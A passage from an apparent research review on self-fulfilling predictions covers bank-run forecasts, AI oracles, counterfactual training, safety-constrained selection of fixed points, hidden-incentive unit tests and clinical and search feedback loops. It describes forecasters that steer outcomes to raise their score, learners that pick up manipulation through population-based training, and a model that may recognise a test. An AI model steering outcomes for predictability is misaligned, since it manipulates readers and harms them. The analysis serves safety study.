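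The first model normally learns from records that predate any published forecast. If 50% of similar banks suffered runs in those years, retraining brings the rate down to 10%, and if 70% did, retraining raises it to 90%. Near the border between these outcomes, sampling error can determine which one is reached. If the true rate is 60%, for example, an estimate from 100 banks has a standard error of about five points, which is enough to lead to either.

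A forecaster that maximizes its expected quadratic score, taking its own influence into account, announces that a run is certain. The run then happens with probability f(1) = 0.946, and the forecast earns an expected score of 0.892. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn 0.82 each. The best low forecast is about 3%, which leads to a run with probability 0.08 and scores 0.844. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is also high, at about 97%, and the run then has a probability of about 94%.

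This preference comes from a small asymmetry in f, not from depositors' welfare. A forecast of 1 brings the outcome within 0.054 of certainty, while a forecast of 0 brings it only within 0.081. If depositors' reactions were mirrored, with the border at 0.4, the same forecaster would announce that no run was possible and would almost always be right.

A forecaster restricted to honest answers can still score better at some fixed points than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper score, a fixed point that lies between other fixed points never scores best. An honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the probability, so a fixed point between two others scores lower than at least one of them. With two outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the lowest or the highest.

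### Harm by accident and harm by search

Maximizing the forecaster's score selects the bank run, while retraining may lead to a likely run because of where the forecaster started. Depositors lose their money either way. The argument for retraining is that it does not search for bad outcomes.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a model whose only objective is the accuracy of its present answer would, if it searched, look for the self-consistent answer with the most predictable outcome. People may act on a harmful forecast even when they would prefer a different outcome. If a trusted model predicts a fall in share prices, each shareholder does better by selling, even though all of them would prefer prices to rise. If people do reject forecasts that look bad, a searching model has an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to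 them, and they may judge distant and unfamiliar futures poorly.

In retraining, by contrast, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which fixed point the forecaster reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a system could be safer because its predictions are honest and it does not optimize its choice of fixed point for any goal. They add that honesty allows another safeguard, since designers can try to use the system only where a single, safe fixed point exists.

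Suppose a question has 1,000 self-consistent answers with equally large basins, and the most predictable one is disastrous. A score-maximizing forecaster always picks the disastrous answer, while an unaimed procedure picks it with a probability of 1 in 1,000. But an oracle answers many questions, and over 1,000 like this one, the unaimed procedure would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster.

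The advantage also shrinks when there are few self-consistent answers. In the bank-run example, 40% of starting forecasts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 lead to the answer in which a run is likely. The argument for unaimed choice is therefore strongest for open-ended questions with many self-consistent answers, few of them harmful, and much weaker for yes-or-no questions about panics.

Retraining does not reach every self-consistent forecast equally often. It never stays at 0.6, and sampling noise makes one of the others more likely. With 20 banks in each round, chance typically moves the forecast by about seven points. These errors fade more slowly around 0.9 than around 0.1, and the border between the basins is 30 points from 0.9 but 50 from 0.1. A rough calculation from the two slopes suggests that the forecaster would occasionally slip from the upper basin into the lower one and almost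 never return. Over a long period it would mostly predict calm, but only because of the shape of f. With the mirror-image reaction, it would mostly predict a run. An accuracy check would not flag a problem in either case.

### Asking about a world without the answer

A forecaster can avoid choosing between fixed points by asking how likely an event would be if nobody ever saw the forecast. In that hypothetical, the forecast has no effect on the event, so the question has a single answer.

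Hubinger and colleagues treat language models as predictors that people steer by supplying evidence. They think that giving a model evidence that people ignore its predictions would make significant progress towards a model that is blind to its own influence. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the evidence may lead the model to an unusual explanation. The most likely one might be that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and the model would then predict what such a world contains.

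Their improved version is close to the counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017. People commit in advance to let a quantum random number generator decide whether anyone reads the answer, then ask the model about the case in which the generator's result means nobody reads it. An unread answer is then a matter of chance and needs no strange explanation. But the model learns about the generator only through observations, which still cannot guarantee that the number was truly random. The hypothetical should also contain no other AI predictors, or people in it should ignore them too, because predictors that model each other bring the self-reference back.

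Heitzig objects to asking the question on the premise "I never learn this answer", because the asker knows that reading the answer will make the premise false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in.

His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Without any forecast the probability of success is 0.4, so the counterfactual answer is 0.4, but once the founder and her investors have read it, the probability falls to 0.31. If she then asks for a forecast that accounts for this reaction and shows it to the investors, the probability falls to 0.23, and further corrections lower it to 0.17, 0.14 and eventually 0.1.

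The objection matters less when people react weakly to the forecast, because the counterfactual answer is then nearly correct. Some readers may also want the counterfactual number. A regulator judging whether a bank is sound may learn more from the probability of a run without a published forecast than from a probability that includes the panic the forecast would cause. But a depositor deciding whether to withdraw needs to know what will happen after other depositors have read the same forecast.

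### Choosing by written criteria

Bengio and colleagues keep the self-referential question and move the choice out of the trained model. Their performative consistency constraint requires a deployed prediction q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Q is the Predictor, x and y are the context and event in the question, and Q̃ is the published answer. This is the fixed-point condition applied to the Predictor's own estimates, so it may have several solutions or none.

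For the bank, the Scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability of a run under each possible published forecast. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would satisfy the constraint, so the Scaffold would have to choose among them. Under the paper's Requirement 5.19, every such choice must follow explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include the training objective, calibration on the fixed dataset, the fixed-point residual (how far a forecast is from satisfying the constraint), static tests, and the Predictor's estimates of harm.

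The accuracy criteria do not distinguish between the bank's three forecasts, since all three come from the same Predictor and have a residual of zero. If the Scaffold chose by residual alone, tiny estimation errors would determine whether it published a 10% or a 90% chance of a run. The harm estimate does distinguish between them. If designers have named a run as the harmful event, the Scaffold publishes 10%.

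The Guardrail then compares the chosen forecast with silence. If 40% of such banks would suffer a run without a forecast, publishing a 10% forecast lowers the risk, while publishing a 90% forecast multiplies the odds of a run by 13.5. But if only 2% would suffer a run without a forecast, even the 10% forecast multiplies the odds by more than five, and a strict Guardrail would publish nothing. The design assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is itself risky need separate analysis. A newspaper that publishes forecasts for every bank but one might start a run on the bank it leaves out.

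When no fixed point exists, the Scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest residual, which helps if that residual is small. In the earlier example, the outcome happens after any forecast below one half and does not happen after any other. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so even the best one is useless.

Choosing the less harmful forecast is a deliberate and open form of steering. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if designers could specify which outcomes are desirable, they could reward predictions that bring those outcomes about, but this would amount to building an agent instead of a predictor. That counts against steering, but the Scaffold's choice is much narrower, since it picks only among answers that will turn out to be accurate, by a rule that people can read. Someone still has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult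 normative question, and say that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the Guardrail and the safety analysis, and no training process optimizes against it.

The method also depends on estimates that ordinary use never tests. The newspaper publishes one forecast for each bank, so its records show only what happened after that forecast. If it always publishes 10%, the Predictor's estimate that 90% would also be self-consistent could be badly wrong without anyone finding out.

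### Answering with a set

Heitzig objects to the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers, not to its influence, and proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule that leaves it nothing to choose.

Requiring only that the outcome's probability lie inside the set once people have seen it is too weak. In the start-up example, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, and no smaller set does, so the oracle would again have to choose. The full range from 0 to 1 also always meets it, but gives the founder no information.

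Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader may narrow the set down to some part of it and act on that part, so he calls a set strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result from readers acting on any part of it:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here f(C′) is the probability of the event after people act on the set C′. The empty set is a subset of every set, and f(∅) is the probability when the oracle gives no answer.

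The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, because enlarging C can only add possible readings, and so can only add probabilities to the right-hand side. The oracle can build this set by starting from the empty set and adding probabilities until nothing new appears. For the start-up, silence leads to 0.4, so the oracle adds 0.4. Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, so it adds that too. Announcing 0.31 alone then adds 0.23, and announcing both 0.4 and 0.31 adds 0.27. Following this procedure literally soon becomes impractical, because a set of 16 numbers has 65,536 subsets.

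The calculation is easy if answers are restricted to intervals. If higher forecasts never make success less likely, small changes in the forecast have small effects, and people's reaction to a range stays within the span of their reactions to the single numbers in it, then the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the probability of success when no answer is given to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. For the start-up, this interval is 0.1 to 0.4. In Heitzig's detailed version of the example, the founder finds ambiguity unsettling, which violates the last condition. The smallest self-consistent set is then the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered points up to 0.40.

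Both answers leave out 0.8 and 0.9, the two optimistic self-consistent forecasts, because the construction starts at 0.4, below the border at 0.8, and never leaves the lower basin. Heitzig also defines an even-handed answer, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the no-answer probability and every self-consistent number. For the start-up, this set runs from 0.10 to 0.90. He regards the choice between the two versions as a modelling decision and leaves open which is better.

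The existence proof directly applies a standard theorem, so there is little reason to doubt it, although the work is a preprint that Heitzig produced with the help of an AI assistant. In practice, the sets become wide where forecasts matter most, and an answer of 10% to 90% is of little use to a founder. An oracle would also have to estimate how people react to sets that nobody has ever announced, which Heitzig lists as an open problem. Even with a fixed rule, the answer depends on estimates. If the probability of a bank run without a forecast is close to 60%, an oracle that reports it as 59% produces an interval from 10% to 59%, and one that reports it as 61% produces an interval from 61% to 90%. A system could therefore still influence the answer by shifting that one estimate by two points.

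### Who makes the selection

Suppose again that 40% of similar banks would suffer a run if nobody published a forecast. The methods then give these results:

| Method | Published forecast | Probability of a run | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quadratic score | 100% | 94.6% | Scoring rule and depositors' reactions |
| Retraining from old records | 10% | 10% | Starting records |
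| Question about a world without the answer | 40% | 35.5% | Wording of the hypothetical |
| Written criteria, least harm first | 10% | 10% | Definition of harm |
| Smallest self-consistent interval | 10–40% | Within the interval | Rate without a forecast, then readers |
| Even-handed interval | 10–90% | Within the interval | Readers |

Retraining and the written criteria give the same answer here only because 40% lies in the lower basin. If 65% of banks would suffer a run without a forecast, retraining ends at 90% and the smallest interval becomes 65–90%. The counterfactual question gives a forecast of 65%, after which the probability of a run is 66%. The written criteria still lead to 10%. They are the only method in the table that would move depositors out of a panic, and the only one that requires somebody to decide beforehand that a panic is bad.

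Under retraining, whoever sets the first forecast controls which fixed point is reached. They may not intend to use that control, but someone who wanted a run could set the first forecast at 0.61, retrain normally, and end with a forecast that passes every test of accuracy. This would be harder if a written criterion determined the choice, because an auditor could read it. Neither retraining nor the scoring rule requires a record of why a particular fixed point was reached.

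Whoever words a counterfactual question has a similar but smaller power. The probability of a bank run differs depending on whether the question assumes that nobody reads this answer, that this newspaper publishes no forecasts, or that no AI forecasts exist. Publishing any of the three probabilities also has effects that are not included in the number.

When a forecast is a set of probabilities, its readers do much of the selecting. Heitzig's definition allows a reader to adopt any part of the set, and whichever part they adopt, the outcome falls inside the set. This gives an ordinary depositor little power, but a newspaper that turns "between 10% and 90%" into the headline "risk of a run as high as 90%" has picked a self-fulfilling forecast for everyone, without the audit that Bengio and colleagues require of the Scaffold.

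Heitzig sees his rule as a candidate criterion for the Scaffold, which could then settle ties without judging harm. He concedes that the Scaffold publishes one output while his rule returns a set. Some ties might need a rule that doesn't depend on judging harm. Suppose that forecasts of 30% and 70% for the success of a referendum are both self-consistent because voters like to join the winning side. If the criterion preferred the less harmful forecast, the oracle's designers would have to decide which result of the vote is more harmful.

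## Experiments in simulation

Researchers have tested parts of this theory in simulations where they specify how people react to a forecast. This lets them check whether a learning procedure behaves as the proofs predict, and what happens when the conditions of the proofs fail. Because the researchers choose how strongly the simulated people react, these experiments cannot measure how strongly real people do.

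### Retraining a credit model on applicants who adapt

Perdomo and colleagues ran repeated retraining on a credit-scoring problem, using real records but simulating how people react to the model. The records come from a public dataset and cover 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. Each record has ten features, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default.

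In the simulation, applicants know the model and adjust three of their features: the share of their available credit that they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. They want a low predicted risk, but a change costs them an amount that grows with its square. Their best response for each of the three features is

x′ = x − εθ,

where θ is the model's weight on that feature. The cheaper it is to change a feature, the larger ε is, and ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map.

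Applicants in this simulation change their features but not whether they repay. The default rate stays at 45% whichever model the bank deploys, whereas in the coin example the forecast caused defaults. All applicants shift their features by the same amount, so adaptation doesn't change their ranking by predicted risk. It only lowers each applicant's predicted log-odds of default by ε times the sum of the squares of the three weights.

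Retraining converged in a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. It converged over a much wider range of ε than the convergence theorem covers. The theorem guarantees convergence only when ε < γ/β. The simulation has γ ≈ 0.054 and β of at least 2, so ε must be below about 0.027, and of the values tested only 0.01 qualifies. Repeated gradient descent also converged for small ε, though more slowly, even though none of the tested values met its stricter condition. The theorem has to cover the worst case for any given β and γ, and this population is evidently not the worst case.

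To compare the stable model with the optimal one, Perdomo and colleagues repeated the experiment with only two features, so they could plot performative risk as a surface. With a small ε, retraining ended close to the optimum. With a large ε, it jumped back and forth without settling. They plot these results but don't report the distance to the optimum as a number. Their general bound on the distance between the stable and optimal models, 2L_zε/γ, is about 0.37L_z at ε = 0.01.

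The simulation treats the 18,357 records as the whole population, so it has no sampling error. It also provides little evidence about the kind of steering people worry about with oracles, because the model doesn't affect whether anyone repays. The optimal model can therefore gain only by choosing weights that make applicants distort their features in a less damaging way.

### Forecasters that maximize their score

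Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters that change the outcome, without training them. For each simulated world, they computed the report with the highest expected quadratic score, assuming the forecaster knows exactly how people will react.

With two outcomes, the reaction is a straight line, f(p) = p* + α(p − p*), where p* is the fixed point and α the slope. The worked case with a fixed point of 0.6 and a slope of 0.3 is one example. Oesterheld and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 and p* over the whole range, and recorded the largest error for each slope. Up to a slope of one half, this error equals their theoretical bound, and the same is true for the logarithmic score. Above one half, the error shrinks again. The formulas give the following values, in percentage points of probability (the paper measures distance over both outcomes, which makes its numbers larger by a factor of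 √2):

| Slope α | Largest error | Honest forecast in that case | Largest distance from the honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 94.4% | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 78.6% | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 50% | 50 |

In every row the forecaster announces that the event is certain. (The errors are the same in the mirror-image cases, where it announces that the event is impossible.) In both the first and last rows, the event then has a probability of 95%, so the two forecasts are equally accurate. After an honest forecast, the probability would have been 94.4% in the first row and 50% in the last, so the forecaster raised the probability by less than one percentage point in the first row and by 45 points in the last. Forecast error is therefore a poor measure of steering when people react strongly.

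Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. In each world, certainty about any one outcome leads to its own randomly drawn set of probabilities, and a mixed forecast leads to the corresponding mixture of those sets. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

| Over 948 worlds | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
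|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between optimal report and resulting probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance between optimal report and fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.100, and moving about eleven produces 0.152. Errors varied widely across worlds, with a quarter below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of people's reaction did, though less reliably. The error bound that uses only the strength of the reaction exceeded the actual error by 0.404 on average. A version that also uses the distance between the report and an even spread over the five outcomes exceeded it by only 0.064, but nobody can calculate it until the forecaster has reported.

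These numbers depend on how the worlds were drawn. The regression lines in the paper imply that the average strength of the reaction was about 0.56, so changing a typical forecast could move the outcome by more than half as much. Few real forecasts have that much influence. The 52 abandoned worlds may also differ from the rest, in a direction that is hard to guess.

Exact retraining would have made no error in any of these worlds, because with random mixtures of this kind it converges to the single fixed point from any start. Linear reactions almost never have more than one fixed point, so the simulation does not apply to cases with several, like the bank run.

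### Unit tests for hidden incentives

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues studied learners that do train, and asked whether changing the training procedure but not the loss can make a learner start steering. They distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually does it. A learner may be too weak to pursue a revealed incentive, so they designed worlds simple enough for even a tiny learner to discover the behaviour. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

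The first test is a prediction problem with two random targets that each average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the forecast for the second target exceeds 0.5, the first target becomes exactly zero in the next round and is therefore perfectly predictable. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first target's variance in the next round. A learner that minimizes only its present loss should keep forecasting zero.

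In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round, and one that always defects scores −½. Training rewards only the current round, so the agent should learn to defect. Defection is the desired result, because cooperation would mean the agent had learned to influence its own future circumstances.

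Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, an outer loop that adjusts the learning process itself. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but many learners now steered. Failures were more common with larger populations and with shorter intervals between replacements.

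Population-based training failed even when it compared learners after every round, so the failure does not seem to arise only because the outer loop looks further ahead than the learners do. That explanation does fit the other outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tried, which failed only when it added up rewards over more than one round. They attribute the failure under single-round comparisons to a correlation between a learner's present and past behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be in a favourable situation, and that advantage counts in favour of its current policy.

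The same correlation can cause failure without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent, which estimates the average reward of each action from its own experience, and set it to ignore future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, and this persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The agent cannot observe its previous move. Whenever it switches to defecting, its defection soon lowers its rewards, and its estimate of defecting's value falls. The result depended on starting the agent with one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and a favourable first round. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

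The Q-learning failure is the most relevant of these results to repeated retraining. The agent received no signal about future rounds, so a rule against rewarding downstream effects might not have prevented the failure. The agent failed because its records did not separate the effect of its present action from the effects of earlier ones.

### The recommendation environment

Krueger and colleagues also built a crude model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, predicts which article a user will click and puts one article at the top of the page. This creates feedback because users become more interested in the type of article they see at the top, and they come back more often if they were already interested in it.

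The two rules guarantee that users change under any training method. In most runs, almost all users were of a single type after a few hundred steps. The experiment compared how fast and how far users changed over 20 trials, with and without population-based training that selected for accuracy. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further.

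More accurate recommenders might change users more for reasons unrelated to selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those from population-based training changed their users less than ordinary ones did below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals. The pattern held only when users arrived or left faster than their interests changed, and when the initial mix of users was roughly even.

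As a remedy, they proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. Each learner moves on before it can benefit from its own actions, and the next learner to arrive gets the benefit instead, so the first gains no advantage in the comparison. In the unit tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training and stopped the Q-learning failures. One exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

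Context swapping did not work in the recommendation environment. It hardly changed how far users drifted under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment diverge, so a recommender that works well for one audience works badly for the next. Real platforms would have the same problem, since their users differ between regions and change over time.

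The experiments are six years old, and the learners are tiny by present standards. There seems to be no published replication and no version of the unit tests for language models.

### Training on unread answers

The opposite approach still bases the reward on events but prevents rewarded answers from affecting them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle whose answers are occasionally, at random, hidden from people and sent to an automatic system, which waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people see what it wrote. Since only unread answers are rewarded, the oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, collecting a thousand training examples takes about 100,000 questions. The automatic system must also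 be able to check every answer it receives, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an unread answer.

Their experiment measures how inaccurate such forecasts become once people do read them. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, a company earns a fixed profit c, which ranges from 0 to 25. If the forecast p is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns

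0.7c + 0.6p.

The network learned only from unread forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, so it forecasts c. A company with a public forecast of c earns 1.3c. For a company with c = 6, the network forecasts 6 and the profit is 7.8. If every company comes up equally often, the average squared error on public forecasts is about 19, or a typical error of between 4 and 5 on profits that average 12.5 without a forecast.

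A self-consistent forecast satisfies p = 0.7c + 0.6p, so p = 1.75c. Retraining on public profits would approach it in steps. For c = 6, successive forecasts would be 6, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, with a limit of 10.5. The self-consistent forecast raises the company's profit by 75%, while the inaccurate forecast, p = c, raises it by 30%. In this model, training on unread answers produces less influence as well as less accuracy, but both results follow from the numbers that Armstrong and O'Rourke chose.

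The experiment has no randomness, so a company's profit is perfectly predictable after any forecast. A forecaster that took its own influence into account would therefore have no reason to prefer an outcome for being easier to predict, and it would also publish 1.75c, with zero error. Because the stable and optimal forecasts coincide, the experiment tests how useful unread training is but not whether it prevents manipulation.

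### Recent work on loops with language models

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment to repeated retraining of a language-model system. It simulates three feedback loops: a synthetic population whose make-up changes with the deployed model, students who receive help that depends on predictions about them, and a router for language models. The router determines which responses the system samples and is then trained on them.

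The simulations examine how much uncertainty remains after several rounds of retraining. An estimation error in one round changes the data in the next, so the error carries over. The results show that ordinary confidence regions can contain the stable model much less often than their stated rate, even after many rounds, because the standard calculation counts only the latest round's sampling error.

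In the video platform example, the share of viewers after a prediction p is b + s·p. Each round of retraining adds fresh sampling error and passes on a fraction s of the old error. If the sampling error has the same variance in every round, the total standard error settles at 1/√(1 − s²) times that of a single round. For s = 0.6 this is 1.25 times, and a nominal 95% interval based on a single round's sampling error contains the true value about 88% of the time. For s = 0.9 it is 2.3 times, and the interval does so only about 61% of the time. A company with strong influence would therefore often get the wrong answer if it used the usual statistical test to check whether its model was stable.

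The router's feedback loop works through the choice of training data. Its forecasts don't change outside events, unlike those of an oracle whose readers act on its answers. There seem to be no published experiments in which a language model forecasts events, changes them by forecasting, and is then retrained on the results.

Hardt has analyzed a related loop mathematically, in which developers train each new language model on a mixture of real text and text from its predecessor. If a fixed share of the data is real in every round, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by the same factor each time. With 10% real text, about 44 rounds remove 99% of the initial error. But if developers keep all earlier text in the pool and add new real and generated text in the same proportions, halving the remaining error takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.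 Both results assume that each model fits its training data perfectly, which real networks do not do. They also assume that the true distribution of text never changes, whereas in performative prediction the true distribution changes in response to the model.

### What small systems leave untested

None of the learners in these simulations had any information about whether anyone reads its forecasts. The credit model is a set of weights, Armstrong and O'Rourke's network receives only a company's identity, and Krueger and colleagues' recommender receives only the user's type. When such a learner does not steer outcomes, this shows that its training signal did not teach it to, which is also what the proofs show. It does not rule out the possibility, which Hudson also raises, that a capable predictor trained on historical data would start choosing forecasts for their effect on its score once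 its forecasts affected outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues' forecasters do maximize their score over all possible reports, but only because the researchers programmed them to.

A failure in a toy simulation is stronger evidence than a success. Population-based training produced steering with an unchanged loss, which shows that the procedure can reward steering, and it would also do so in a larger network. How much steering results in practice depends on how easily the predictor can learn people's reactions, and the unit tests made that as easy as possible.

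Researchers could use the bank-run example to test a capable language model. When half of all banks suffered runs in the old records, retraining ends at a low forecast, while a score-maximizing forecaster forecasts a run with certainty. Both answers reverse if depositors react in the mirror-image way. If a model had learned from such records and knew that depositors would read its forecast, its answers would show which kind of forecaster it resembled. A reassuring result would be weaker evidence than a worrying one, because the model might have recognized the test.

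## Evidence from deployed prediction systems

Few field studies measure how strongly people react to predictions, and none of the studies below follows a system through several rounds of retraining. The most direct measurement comes from web search, where a platform predicts which result a user wants and shows it first.

### Search rankings

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran a randomized field experiment on Google and Bing with 85 people who installed a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It made any change before the page appeared, and early testers gave no sign of noticing. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

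Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when the extension moved it to second, and about 16% in third. On pages with a shopping box, advertisements, boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced clicks on the first result by 66%. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, but the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom during its antitrust case against Google. For search advertisements, Hardt and colleagues cite an observational estimate that the top slot attracts 21% more clicks than the second.

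Whichever order the extension chose, the top result received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tested are close to performatively stable. An engine that ranked results purely by clicks would therefore keep whichever order it started with. However, the usual first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when moved there, which suggests that Google's order reflects relevance better than the alternatives. This difference was visible only because the extension tried the other orders.

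Nobody retrained a ranking on these clicks, so the experiment measured how strong the influence is but not where a feedback loop would end. It also measured clicks, not whether users found what they needed. The analysis assumes that the order of results in one search does not affect behaviour in later ones, so it leaves out any lasting change in habits.

### Clinical forecasts that stay accurate while patients do worse

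Doctors sometimes treat patients with a poor predicted outcome less aggressively. For example, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare such patients futile treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when a hospital starts to use a model in this way. It presents theorems and numerical experiments but uses no patient data.

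In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then stops treating patients whose predicted chance of survival is low. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

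In this illustrative example, the two groups are equal in size. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, only 25% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. The hospital treats patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 50%. The last column gives the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counted as half.

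| Stage | Forecast for fast-growing tumours | Radiotherapy | Survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 40% | yes | 40% | 0.60 |
| After deployment | 40% | no | 25% | 0.68 |
| After retraining | 25% | no | 25% | 0.68 |

The model ranks patients better after deployment because the patients it marked as likely to die now die more often. Because of the policy, fifteen fewer of every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours survive to six months.

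A rising AUC does not always indicate harm. If the hospital had treated nobody and then started treating only patients with good forecasts, those patients would benefit and the AUC would rise. Conversely, a model that directs preventive care to high-risk patients can lose accuracy because the care works. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts mortality forecasts that lead doctors to withdraw treatment with readmission forecasts that prompt follow-up care and so prevent the readmission. The first kind of model would do better on an accuracy check than the second.

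Calibration is more informative. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a forecast of 40%, 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and remains so after deployment, then its use did not change treatment for any group in which treatment makes a difference. In the example, the original model fails this test because it forecasts 40% and only 25% survive.

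Retraining removes this warning, because the retrained model correctly forecasts 25%, the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy, and further retraining returns the same model. Its accuracy then stays as steady as that of a model that affects no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a single deployment without retraining, but this consequence follows from their set-up. If the hospital's cut-off were 30% instead, forecasts of 40% and 25% would both be self-consistent. If the first model mistakenly forecast 28%, the hospital would stop the treatment, and the forecast would then seem from the records to have been too optimistic.

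*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case. A hospital uses a model to deny patients a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machine improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI concentrate on predictive performance. They recommend trials that randomly give some clinicians access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians.

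### Scotland's emergency-admission score

SPARRA, a score that the Scottish health service has used since 2006, predicts each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months. General practitioners can see their patients' scores and plan preventive care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports on the fourth version, trained on records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. The third version was in use throughout those years, so the training data include any effects it had on patients.

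The study compares the two versions' accuracy on real records but does not measure how much the score changed admissions. The AUC is 0.781 for the old version and 0.799 for the new one. Among the 50,000 people each version rated at highest risk, about 4,000 more of the new version's group were later admitted. The old version's success could explain part of this gap, because if doctors prevented some admissions among the patients it flagged, those patients would count as its errors.

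Liley and colleagues also trained a model on early records and found that its accuracy did not decline over the next three years. This is reassuring about ageing data, but it is weak evidence about how using a score changes outcomes, because the old score was in use during both the training and test periods.

Updating such a score can also lead doctors to stop care that works. Suppose a patient has a 40% risk without preventive care and a 32% risk with it, and doctors give the care when the score is above 35%. A new model trained on the resulting records predicts 32%, so the doctors stop the care and the risk returns to 40%. The next update would start the cycle again. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites a theoretical result that naive updating can make models worse in this kind of setting.

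No Scottish data show whether this happens. The health service did not update the third version between 2013 and 2023, so a decade of use provides at most one round of retraining. Such long gaps between updates are common in medicine. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that models in clinical use often lack any strategy for updating.

### Policing forecasts

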